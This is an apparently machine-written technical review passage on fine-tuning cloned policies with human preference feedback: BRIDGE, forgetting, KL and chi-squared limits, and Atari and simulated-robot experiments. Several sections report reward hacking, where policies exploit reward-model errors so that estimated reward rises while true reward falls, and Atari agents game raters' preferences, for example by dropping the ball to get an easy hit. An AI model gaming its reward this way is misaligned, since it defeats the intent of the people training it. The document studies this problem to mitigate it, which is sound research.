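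The two approaches suit different situations. With fixed data, a learner gains nothing by choosing an uncertain action, because no new information will arrive before the policy goes into use. An online learner can ask about the result, and if it never tries anything uncertain, it can't find out whether the sidestep prevents falls. Whether caution or exploration matters more depends on how much damage a bad trial does. BRIDGE's optimism does little harm in a simulator or a game, but on a robot that breaks when it falls, even a few accidents may do more damage than the information is worth.

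BRIDGE adds together two kinds of uncertainty that carry different risks. Uncertainty about preferences can concern behavior the robot has mastered, such as whether people prefer long strides to short ones, and the robot can settle this by showing both. Uncertainty about dynamics concerns situations where nobody knows what will happen next, and the robot has to enter them to learn more. A more cautious version could keep the preference term and subtract the dynamics term. The learner would still ask about stride length and would avoid slips, but it would probably not discover the sidestep.

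### Allowing for the quality of the data

BRIDGE has no parameter for the expert's skill. Every demonstration adds equally to the counts and shrinks the radius by the same rule. The warmPref-PS algorithm instead starts from comparisons that a rater made before online learning began, and weights them by an estimate of the rater's competence.

One can express competence as a factor $c$ in the Bradley–Terry model:

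$$\Pr(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(u(\tau^1)-u(\tau^2))}}$$

When two runs differ by one unit, a rater with $c=1$ picks the better one 73% of the time. With $c=0.25$, this falls to 56%, and with $c=0$, the rater picks at random. If the learner knows that one run is better by one unit but not which, an answer from the rater with $c=1$ multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen run by 2.7, and an answer from the rater with $c=0.25$ multiplies them by 1.28. Four matching answers from the second rater therefore provide as much evidence as one from the first. The parameter $\beta_D$ in DemPref similarly sets how strongly demonstrations count as evidence.

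PS stands for posterior sampling, which also explores less aggressively than BRIDGE. The learner draws one possible utility function at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true, so it tries an unusual behavior with about the same probability that it assigns to that behavior being the best. In every round, BRIDGE chooses the most uncertain pair of remaining policies, however unlikely either is to be the best.

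Agnihotri and colleagues address a related problem for complete runs instead of single choices. Their offline comparisons may be biased, may concern behavior unlike what the learner will produce, and may come from a rater who judges poorly. As in warmPref-PS, the initial data may be wrong. In BRIDGE, errors in the initial data can exclude the best policy before the first preference query.

BRIDGE's restriction weakened when Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions in Gridworld with random ones. With 1,000 demonstrations and 20% of actions replaced, 95% of the candidate policies stayed in the ball, compared with 8% for clean data. The radius formula has no term for noise, so this result must come from elsewhere in the procedure. One possible route is $\gamma_{\min}$, because random actions create very rare state-action pairs, and a lower $\gamma_{\min}$ makes the radius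 larger.

Such an effect would protect the learner against random mistakes but not consistent ones, which look the same in the data as deliberate choices.

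## Drift away from the cloned policy

Fine-tuning can improve a cloned policy only by changing it, so the second stage is meant to move the policy some distance from the clone. Suppose a robot arm gripped the cup by the handle in 10% of runs after cloning and does so in 90% after fine-tuning. The KL divergence of the new policy from the clone is then about 1.76 nats, whether the change helps or harms. The change corrects the expert's habit if people prefer the handle grip, but it does harm if that grip spills coffee and the reward model misses the spills.

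Harmful drift has three main causes. Practice on the early part of a task can erase skills the policy needs later in the task. The policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. It can also enter states that appear neither in the demonstrations nor in the runs people compared, where the clone's actions and the estimated reward are both unreliable.

### Losing skills before using them

A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update that improves behavior in one state can worsen it in another. The agent corrects this through trial and error if it keeps visiting the second state. While it is still practicing the beginning of a run, however, it doesn't correct damage to skills it needs only near the end.

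*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. The agent observes $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. Given observation $o$, it steps right with probability $1/(1+e^{-(wo+b)})$, where $w$ and $b$ are its only parameters.

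Suppose $c=0.5$ and the agent has practiced only the way back, which gave it $w=-2$ and $b=-4$. It steps left on the way back 99.3% of the time, but steps right on the way out only 4.7% of the time. Training it on the way out until it steps right there 99.3% of the time moves the parameters to $w=-5.2$ and $b=2.4$. It now steps left on the way back only 55% of the time, because both parts of the task share $b$, and training on the way out raised it. In the experiments, a smaller $c$ made the agent rely more on $b$ and forget more.

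Wołczyk and colleagues found the same problem in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Their starting policy was cloned from 115 billion recorded transitions of AutoAscend, a rule-based program. The clone scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so fine-tuning began with almost no practice on later ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the game's score made the policy worse, and it never recovered. Kickstarting, which penalizes the learner for differing from the clone in the states the learner currently visits, raised the score to over 10,000. Replaying AutoAscend's recorded moves with an imitation loss also beat the clone, though by less.

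In a four-stage task for a simulated robot arm, the starting policy could already do the last two stages. After only 100,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate on the last stage had fallen to zero, although the network still gave some correct actions a high probability. The fine-tuned policy ended up no better than one trained from scratch. When fine-tuning also replayed the starting policy's own actions from the last two stages, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of runs.

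Kickstarting failed completely on the robot task because it made the learner copy the starting policy even in the first two stages, which the starting policy couldn't complete. In NetHack, one branch of the dungeon contains box-pushing puzzles that bring no immediate points but unlock useful equipment. The learner's early runs never got that far, so kickstarting, which applies its penalty in the states the learner visits, couldn't preserve the skill. Replaying the expert's moves kept the learner practicing it. A designer therefore needs to know which parts of the clone's behavior are worth keeping. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that these methods can prevent improvement if the starting policy is poor.

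The average score is a bad way to detect whether a policy has lost the ability to handle later stages, because a policy that never reaches them gets the same score either way. Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first reached a given level and let the learner continue from there. An engineer with a simulator can do the same, but someone has to put a physical robot into the later state by hand.

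### When reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, seem to report the opposite, since reinforcement learning preserved old skills well. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on math, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Some models learned from a success-or-failure reward, with no KL penalty, and others learned to imitate given answers. They then tested unrelated skills, such as general knowledge or opening drawers. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their old skills, while those trained by imitation lost a good deal.

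Forgetting depended mainly on how far a model had moved from its starting policy $\pi_0$. In a small experiment with images of digits, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse divergence, which KL penalties normally use, explained 93%, and measures of change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ explained 71%.

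The digit task shows why a policy moves less when it learns from its own attempts. The model had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose the starting model gives all ten digits equal probability. A new policy that splits its answers equally among the five even digits has a divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ of $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats, while one that always answers "4" has a divergence of $\log 10\approx 2.3$ nats. Reinforcement learning tends toward the first policy because it reinforces whichever correct answers the model already produces. Imitation moves the model toward whatever labels it is given. When Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the labels closest to the starting model, the model forgot even less with imitation than with reinforcement learning.

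Comparisons between the learner's own runs should have some of the same advantage, although Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test them. But a small divergence early in fine-tuning is not evidence that the skills needed later in the task have survived. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on inputs from the task the model was practicing. In NetHack, the damage occurred on levels the learner wasn't reaching, so a divergence measured on its own runs wouldn't reflect it.

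### Exploiting errors in the reward model

A reward model is most reliable on behavior similar to what people compared. Training pushes estimated reward up, so it favors runs that the model overrates. If true quality and the model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a run with an estimated reward 2 above average has a true quality only 1 above average, on average. This kind of error makes the gains smaller than they seem but can't turn them into losses. A loss requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as behavior becomes less like what people compared.

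Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured both the gains and the losses. They began with language models that had learned from human demonstrations, which makes their setup an instance of the two-stage method. A large reward model played the part of the human and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from 90% of these labels, and policies trained against the smaller models. The score from the large model first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{BC}})}$, it followed the curve

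$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the whole gain is gone at $d=e^{a/b}$. The KL divergence at that point is $e^2\approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. If $a$ is three times $b$, the true reward peaks at 55 nats and is back at the clone's level at 403.

More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced exploitation, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were hardly better than chance. That threshold applies to language, and Christiano and colleagues needed only 700 answers for simulated robots, whose behavior is much simpler. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons, so a designer can't use the curve to work out how far a policy can safely move after, say, 300 answers.

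Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for the rise and fall in performance than for the exact formula.

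In these experiments, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. Collecting more comparisons during training can correct the reward model, because once the policy exploits an error, the resulting runs appear in later comparisons. This works only if raters can see what is wrong and the behavior is common enough. A fault that occurs in 1% of runs would appear only about six times in 300 comparisons of two runs each.

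New comparisons can also detect exploitation. Suppose the reward model predicts that people will prefer the current policy's run to the clone's 88% of the time, but they prefer it in only 60 of 100 new comparisons. The sampling error is about 5 percentage points, too small to explain the gap. A rising estimated reward can't replace this test because exploitation also raises the estimate.

### Reaching unfamiliar states

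A policy can end up far from the clone's usual states even if each of its actions looks ordinary. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the learned policy doses insulin under a reward that puts too much weight on the drug's cost. It typically gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

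For example, a robot that steps left or right with equal probability is typically about 22 steps from where it started after 500 steps. Raising the probability of a left step to 55% adds a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats per step, but the robot then ends up 50 steps to the left on average. The demonstrations might contain few examples of what to do there.

An engineer can detect drift by training a classifier to distinguish states the learner visits from states the clone visits. If the classifier is right most of the time, the learner is visiting states the clone rarely or never reaches. The classifier doesn't show whether those states are harmful, so the engineer should have people compare runs that pass through them.

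### Comparing limits on movement

If the clone takes an action with probability 0.001, a policy that makes that action certain at one step adds $\log 1000\approx 6.9$ nats to its KL divergence from the clone. Averaged over a 500-step run, this is only 0.014 nats per step, even if that one action determines the outcome of the run. With a KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.25, the total penalty for the change is 1.7 units of reward, so a reward model that overestimates the result by 2 units is enough to outweigh it.

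A hard distance ball like the one Macuglia and colleagues use doesn't depend on the size of the estimated reward. For deterministic policies, a Hellinger radius of 0.1 lets up to 1% of runs change, with no limit on the harm in those runs. If a good run is worth 1 and a broken leg subtracts 500, a policy inside the ball can lose 5 per run on average.

A third option is to restrict individual actions. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) allow only actions to which the clone gives at least some minimum probability (*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, an earlier version of *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*). For continuous actions, the learner may adjust each component of the clone's action by at most a fixed amount. With a minimum probability of 0.01, the learner can't take the 1-in-1,000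 action, however high its estimated reward. But it can take ten 1-in-100 actions in a row, a sequence that the clone would produce once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A policy that always takes this sequence has a KL divergence of 46 nats from the clone.

Xu and colleagues tested this restriction on nine data sets from three simulated walking and running robots. Their cloned policies imitated recorded behavior of mixed quality, and a program used the true reward to answer the preference queries. The restriction averaged a score of 74.4, compared with 58.9 for a KL penalty, 57.9 for no penalty and 48.8 for the clone. The KL penalty scored higher than the restriction on two of the nine data sets. In several runs without the restriction, the estimated reward rose while the true reward fell. The scores are for the best policy found during training, which a designer could not identify without knowing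 the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues limit where the policy spends its time instead. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{BC}}(s,a)}-1$$

where $\mu_{\text{BC}}$ is the same share for the clone. If the 1-in-1,000 action takes the robot somewhere else for almost the whole run, the square root of this divergence is about 32, and dividing by the number of steps doesn't make it small.

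The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the learned and the true reward under the clone, and let $g$ be the new policy's gain over the clone, in standard deviations of the respective reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$g_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(g_{\text{learned}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

as long as the policy visits no state-action pair that the clone never visits. A lower correlation calls for a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee.

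Their experiments used rewards that were deliberately flawed. The table gives the true reward for three simulations, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
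| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

The penalty on actions prevented most of the damage in all three settings but clearly improved results only in traffic control, while the penalty on visits improved results in all three. These results use the best penalty strength in each case, and the researchers needed the true reward to find it. The method also depends on a classifier to estimate the divergence. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two penalties are the same.

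### The limits applied to one slip

The walking robot from earlier can be used to compare all four limits. It slips in 2% of runs, and the clone then falls, on average halfway through the run. Suppose that after a slip, the clone sidesteps with probability 0.001 and lunges forward with the same probability. The sidestep saves the run, whereas the lunge breaks a leg and leaves the robot on the ground for the rest of it. The table shows how far a new policy moves from the clone if it always sidesteps or always lunges after a slip.

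| Limit | Always sidestep | Always lunge |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per run | 0.14 nats | 0.14 nats |
| Hellinger distance | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Minimum action probability of 0.01 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Square root of chi-squared divergence of visits | 0.22 | 3.2 |

Only the penalty on visits distinguishes the sidestep from the lunge. After a sidestep, the robot returns to ordinary walking, which the clone does almost all the time, while the leg broken in the lunge keeps it in a state the clone almost never enters. This difference disappears if the state describes only the robot's posture, because a robot with a broken leg looks the same as one that has fallen, and the clone already spends 1% of its time on the ground. The value for the lunge then drops from 3.2 to about 0.2.

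Even for the sidestep, the guarantee requires a good reward model. The robot earns reward only while upright, so staying upright 100% of the time instead of 99% raises its reward by 0.1 standard deviations. If the learned reward rises by the same amount, the theorem guarantees a true improvement only when the correlation is above about 0.89. The sidestep is just as useful when the correlation is weaker, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is an improvement.

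### Objections to the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that an explicit KL penalty had no benefit over stopping training earlier. At the same distance from the starting policy, penalized runs had a higher estimated reward than unpenalized runs, but no higher true reward. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Early stopping requires detecting when the true reward peaks, which takes new human judgments.

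Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, identify a problem with clones for continuous control. Such a clone usually predicts an average action $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$. They found that $\sigma_0$ shrinks toward zero in states far from the demonstrations, exactly where the clone should be least certain. For a learner with average action $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is proportional to

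$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

Suppose the two policies' average actions differ by 0.1 and the learner's standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 nats if the cloned policy's standard deviation $\sigma_0$ is also 0.1, but about 10,000 nats if $\sigma_0$ is 0.001. In the second case, the penalty forces the learner to copy the cloned policy's action, even though that action is effectively a guess.

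Setting a minimum for $\sigma_0$ prevents such extreme values, but the penalty still pulls the learner toward the clone's poor guess. Rudner and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Their objection is to overconfident clones, so it applies much less to better ones.

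*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that an uncertain clone permits too much. A clone that averages over all the demonstrators the data haven't ruled out gives some probability to actions the real demonstrator would never take. For example, if the expert never took one of four possible actions in 1,000 visits to a state, the posterior formula of Wagenmaker and colleagues still gives that action a probability of 1/1,004. The penalty for a policy that always takes that action is then 6.9 nats, whereas it would be infinite if measured against an expert who would never take it.

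The proposed remedy is a pessimistic clone that assigns low probabilities when it is unsure and asks a person for help. If its settings are cautious enough, every policy within a given KL divergence of this clone is also within that divergence of the real demonstrator. However, there may be no such policy, and the clone may never stop needing human help. Rudner and colleagues want the clone to allow many actions in unfamiliar states so that the learner can improve there, while the pessimistic clone allows hardly any because one of them could be disastrous. No single clone can do both, so the choice depends on whether mistakes in those states are acceptable for the robot.

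Another objection is that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this. Suppose the clone has a $1/t^2$ chance of producing a run with an estimated reward above $t$, and a new policy raises this chance to $10/t$ but otherwise behaves like the clone. The new policy's average estimated reward is higher by at least about 10, however large $t$ is, but its KL divergence from the clone is only about 0.08 nats for $t=1000$ and about 0.00015 nats for $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The policy can therefore look much better while staying almost identical to the clone, without any real improvement. If the clone's chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats.

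Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. The scores that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The proof shows only that bad policies with a low divergence exist, and training may not find them.

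In the theory behind BRIDGE, features and weights have a maximum length, so no run can have an unlimited estimated reward. But a run with an ordinary estimated reward can still destroy the robot.

### Limiting harm instead of distance

Because distance is a poor measure of harm, some methods measure harm separately. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, ask people separately which of a language model's responses is more helpful and which is more harmful. The answers about harm are used to train a cost model. The learner then maximizes helpfulness subject to limits on the estimated cost and on the KL divergence.

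The algorithm then tests the finished model on prompts kept out of training. It computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost and returns no model if the bound is above the limit. Suppose the limit is zero, the measured average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 1. The 95% upper bound is 0.002 with 1,000 prompts, so the model fails, but it drops to −0.013 with 2,000 prompts, so the model passes.

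This guarantee applies to the estimated cost, so it can be wrong if the cost model is wrong. It also covers only the average cost, which a rare disaster may barely change. For a robot trained outside a simulator, the test comes too late to prevent accidents during training.

### The price of a tight limit

Suppose the robot's owner wants fine-tuning to add no more than one fall per 1,000 runs. For deterministic policies, a Hellinger radius of $\sqrt{0.001}\approx 0.03$ guarantees this. It also rules out always sidestepping after a slip, so most of the robot's current falls would remain. A radius of 0.15 allows the sidestep but also the lunge.

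Whether the robot then learns to sidestep or lunge depends on the reward model, but 300 comparisons have only about a 1% chance of including even one sidestep. The designer could wait to widen the limit until people have compared sidesteps with lunges, but someone first has to produce those runs, in a simulator or on a robot held up by a harness.

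## Experiments in games and simulated control

The two-stage method had its first broad test on Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games while hiding the score from them. The researchers could still use the score to check how well the agents played, which isn't possible in the tasks the method is meant for.

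### Cloning and comparing in Atari

An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game, which came to between 12 and 84 minutes of play. The agent was a network that estimated how much future reward each action would bring and nearly always took the action with the highest estimate. It learned from the demonstrations with a margin loss instead of the log loss. The margin loss is zero only if the estimate for the expert's action is at least 1 higher than the estimate for every other action. If the estimate is 5 for the expert's action and 4.5 for the next best, the loss is 0.5.

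The clone then played, and a rater compared 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips from its games. A second network learned a reward from these comparisons. The agent trained further on the demonstrations using this reward, then played for 50 million steps while new comparisons updated the reward model. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons, which would take about nine hours at the rate of 750 per hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Even in these runs, the clips covered less than 1% of the agent's play.

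The demonstrations influenced the agent throughout training because they stayed in the memory it trained from and the margin loss kept its full weight. This makes the method an example of the added imitation loss described earlier. One version also used the demonstrations to train the reward model, by pairing each of the 1,000 clips in the first batch with a random expert clip and automatically labeling the expert's clip as preferred. These labels made up two-thirds of the first batch but only 13% of all labels by the end, so their influence faded as annotators compared more clips.

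In most runs, a program answered the questions by comparing the points earned in the two clips. The table gives average scores for runs with 6,800 such answers. The last column gives scores for agents that had the demonstrations and received the game score at every step.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and visible score |
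|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

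### What each kind of feedback added

According to the paper's results section, adding comparisons to imitation raised the score in eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye. The abstract gives seven, possibly because it refers to agents with only about 1,000 answers, for which the discussion also gives seven. Clones play most Atari games badly, so they were a weak baseline. The agents still scored less than the demonstrator in six games, and in Montezuma's Revenge they scored less than a tenth as much. Ibarz and colleagues count Pong and Enduro as the games in which their agents beat the demonstrator. In the paper's table, the agents' average score in Breakout is also higher than the demonstrator's, although results in that game varied widely from run to run.

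The demonstrations mattered most in games where an untrained agent seldom earns points. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In a large share of the clip pairs from these two games, the agent earned no points in either clip, so the rater had no reason to prefer one. In Q*bert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 answers from the rater did better than agents with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. In most of the remaining games, the demonstrations made no significant difference.

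A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. The first episode probably shows the agent how to reach the places where it can earn points, and later episodes mostly repeat the same route.

The learning algorithm also affected the results. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used a different algorithm, A3C, to train agents from comparisons alone. It reached 13,000 points in Q*bert with 5,500 answers, nearly as many as the newer agents reached with demonstrations. In Beamrider it scored 10,000, more than twice the newer agents' score, but in Enduro it scored 0. In Q*bert, the demonstrations may therefore have helped partly by making up for a weakness of the newer algorithm.

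In Enduro, a driving game, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert drove poorly and the imitation loss kept pulling the agent toward imitating it. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out the loss during training, the Enduro score rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell. A fixed decay schedule such as DAPG's would have the same problem, because the right schedule depends on how good the expert is.

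The automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Private Eye, using comparisons without them made the agent much worse than the clone. The automatic labels lowered the score in Breakout, where good players knock a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The expert never did this, but the labels still marked the expert's play as better.

The researchers blanked out part of the screen to hide the score, and at one point they accidentally did this slightly differently for the demonstrations than for the agent's own games. The agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. The cloned behavior was fragile under this covariate shift, although the difference would not bother a human player.

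### Human raters

In further runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning answered the questions. Beamrider was the only game in which these agents did better than those trained on the program's answers. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each game had only one run with human raters, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

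The contractors gave a wrong answer 5–10% of the time. In tests where the program made random mistakes at similar rates, performance fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also valued different things from the games' designers. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive.

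A comparison also doesn't record how much better one clip is. The answer is the same whether an outcome worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100. This caused problems in Seaquest, a submarine game, even when the program gave the answers. The agent never learned to surface, because staying down gave it more time to shoot enemies, and the points for that outweighed the small penalty for losing the game. The reward model also failed to capture how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface.

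### Freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward model was updated as they trained, although a finished reward model might be expected to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its estimated reward kept rising while its true score collapsed.

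The same reward model had guided a successful agent, so its errors must have been harmless for that agent's behavior. The new agent found other behavior that the model overrated, and there were no new comparisons to correct the model. When the reward model kept learning, the researchers saw only temporary drops of this kind. The experiment therefore supports the argument that new comparisons can correct exploitation. The tests by Gao and colleagues lacked this correction because they used a fixed reward model.

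Correction takes time, however. The program gave feedback after every 100,000 steps, but the contractors gave it only about every six hours, during which the agent played about 1.2 million steps, or about 22 hours of game time. An agent can exploit an error for that long before anyone sees it, which does no damage in a game but could on a robot.

### BRIDGE in four simulated tasks

The Atari agents had no fixed limit on how far they could move from the clone. Macuglia and colleagues tested such a limit on four smaller tasks by restricting the agent to the ball of policies around the clone.

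| Task | What the agent does | Steps per run | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarMDP | Moves between 5 states, with moves succeeding 70% of the time | 8 | 2 |
| Gridworld | Crosses a 4-by-4 grid to a goal | 10 | 10 |
| Reacher | Moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a random target | 50 | 20 |
| Ant | Walks forward on four legs without flipping over | 100 | 30 |

The experiments compared BRIDGE with the cloned policy and with the online preference algorithm that Saha, Pacchiano and Lee introduced in *Dueling RL*, which does not use a ball of policies around the clone. BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than both in all four tasks. The main text says the results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, but the appendix lists 30 runs for the two discrete tasks. In StarMDP and Reacher, BRIDGE also narrowed down its candidate policies faster than the preference baseline.

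The clone doesn't learn, so it adds the same regret each round. Any learner that eventually does better than the clone will have lower cumulative regret if the experiment lasts long enough, so the preference baseline is the more demanding comparison.

These experiments also measured regret differently from the theory. In the theory, each round's regret depends on both policies that ran, while in the experiments it depends only on the policy that the learner currently considers best. Suppose the expert's policy is worth 10, the learner runs policies worth 9 and 2, and it considers the first of them best. The regret for this round is 4.5 in the theory, which averages the shortfalls of 1 and 8, but only 1 in the experiments. The results therefore show how quickly BRIDGE finds a good policy, but they leave out most of the losses from its trial runs, which are the main reason to measure regret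 for a robot that can break.

The researchers chose Ant because the cloned policy soon walks almost as well as the expert but keeps a small chance of flipping over, but they cut the runs from the usual 1,000 steps to 100, which hides much of this risk. With a 0.1% chance of flipping at each step, about 10% of the short runs would end in a flip, compared with 63% of the long ones.

### More demonstrations, clean and corrupted

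A separate Gridworld test measured how much the ball restricts the search. Macuglia and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table gives the percentage of candidate policies that stayed in the ball, averaged over 100 runs.

| Demonstrations | No actions replaced | 10% replaced | 20% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
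| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With clean data, using 100 times as many demonstrations cuts the share of policies that remain by a factor of about 12. Macuglia and colleagues describe this as roughly $1/\sqrt n$ scaling, which would give a factor of 10. But the theorem's rate applies to the radius of the ball, and the number of policies inside the ball need not be proportional to its radius. The decline is also uneven. Increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 20 removes less than 8% of the policies, while increasing them from 40 to 80 removes half of those that remained.

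With corrupted data, additional demonstrations soon stop helping. At 10% corruption, 1,000 demonstrations restrict the search no more than 80 do. At 20%, only about one in nine 10-step demonstrations has no replaced actions, and the ball keeps more than 90% of the policies however many demonstrations there are. The test measured only how many policies remained, so it doesn't show whether the best policy was among them or how much regret a learner would have had.

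The table also can't explain BRIDGE's low regret in the main Gridworld test, where 10 demonstrations were enough to exclude nearly all the candidates. The two tests probably used different settings.

The tests that measured regret used very good experts. In the two discrete tasks the expert was the computed optimal policy, and in Ant it was a policy trained until it stopped improving. The regret results therefore don't show BRIDGE correcting a poor demonstrator, which the Atari agents did in Pong and Enduro.

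On Reacher, more demonstrations lowered the regret, probably because they improved the candidate policies. BRIDGE quickly settled on the best of its candidates, so further improvement had to come from better ones. Because the candidates were noisy copies of the clone, a better clone produced better candidates. In the theorem, demonstrations help instead by shrinking the set of policies that the learner has to search.

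### Radius and feature map

An intermediate radius worked best on Reacher. A radius that is too large only wastes questions, but one that is too small lowers the learner's return in every round. For example, if the best policy inside the ball is worth 0.5 less than the best one outside it, the learner loses at least 0.5 per round, or at least 100 over 200 rounds. A designer who is unsure should therefore err towards a larger ball, unless policies far from the clone are dangerous.

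The choice of features had an even larger effect. The true reward on Reacher depends on the arm's distance from the target and on the squared size of its torques. Macuglia and colleagues compared three feature maps:

- the average squared distance and average squared torque, which nearly reproduce the true reward
- the average of all states and actions
- only the last state of the run

BRIDGE and the preference baseline both learned much more easily with the first map. With the second and third maps, they learned more slowly and ended with worse policies, though the second worked somewhat better than the third.

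Average torque can't represent a penalty on squared torque. For example, an arm that applies no torque and an arm that shakes in place by alternating between +1 and −1 both have an average torque of zero, but their average squared torques are 0 and 1. If their other averages match, the learner can't distinguish them, even if the rater prefers the still arm every time. The feature-based ball has the same problem. If the clone holds still, the ball includes the shaking arm at any radius.

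In Reacher, the best features required knowing the reward in advance, so the results with general-purpose features are a better guide for tasks without a known reward. This problem doesn't arise in Gridworld, where rewards depend only on the agent's location and the features count its visits to each location. The true reward is therefore exactly a weighted sum of the features, as the theory assumes.

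### Differences between the theory and the tests

In Reacher and Ant, the cloned policy and its noisy copies did not change during the test, so "fine-tuning" meant choosing the best of them. An agent could not have learned a new skill, such as the walking robot's sidestep, unless the random noise happened to produce it.

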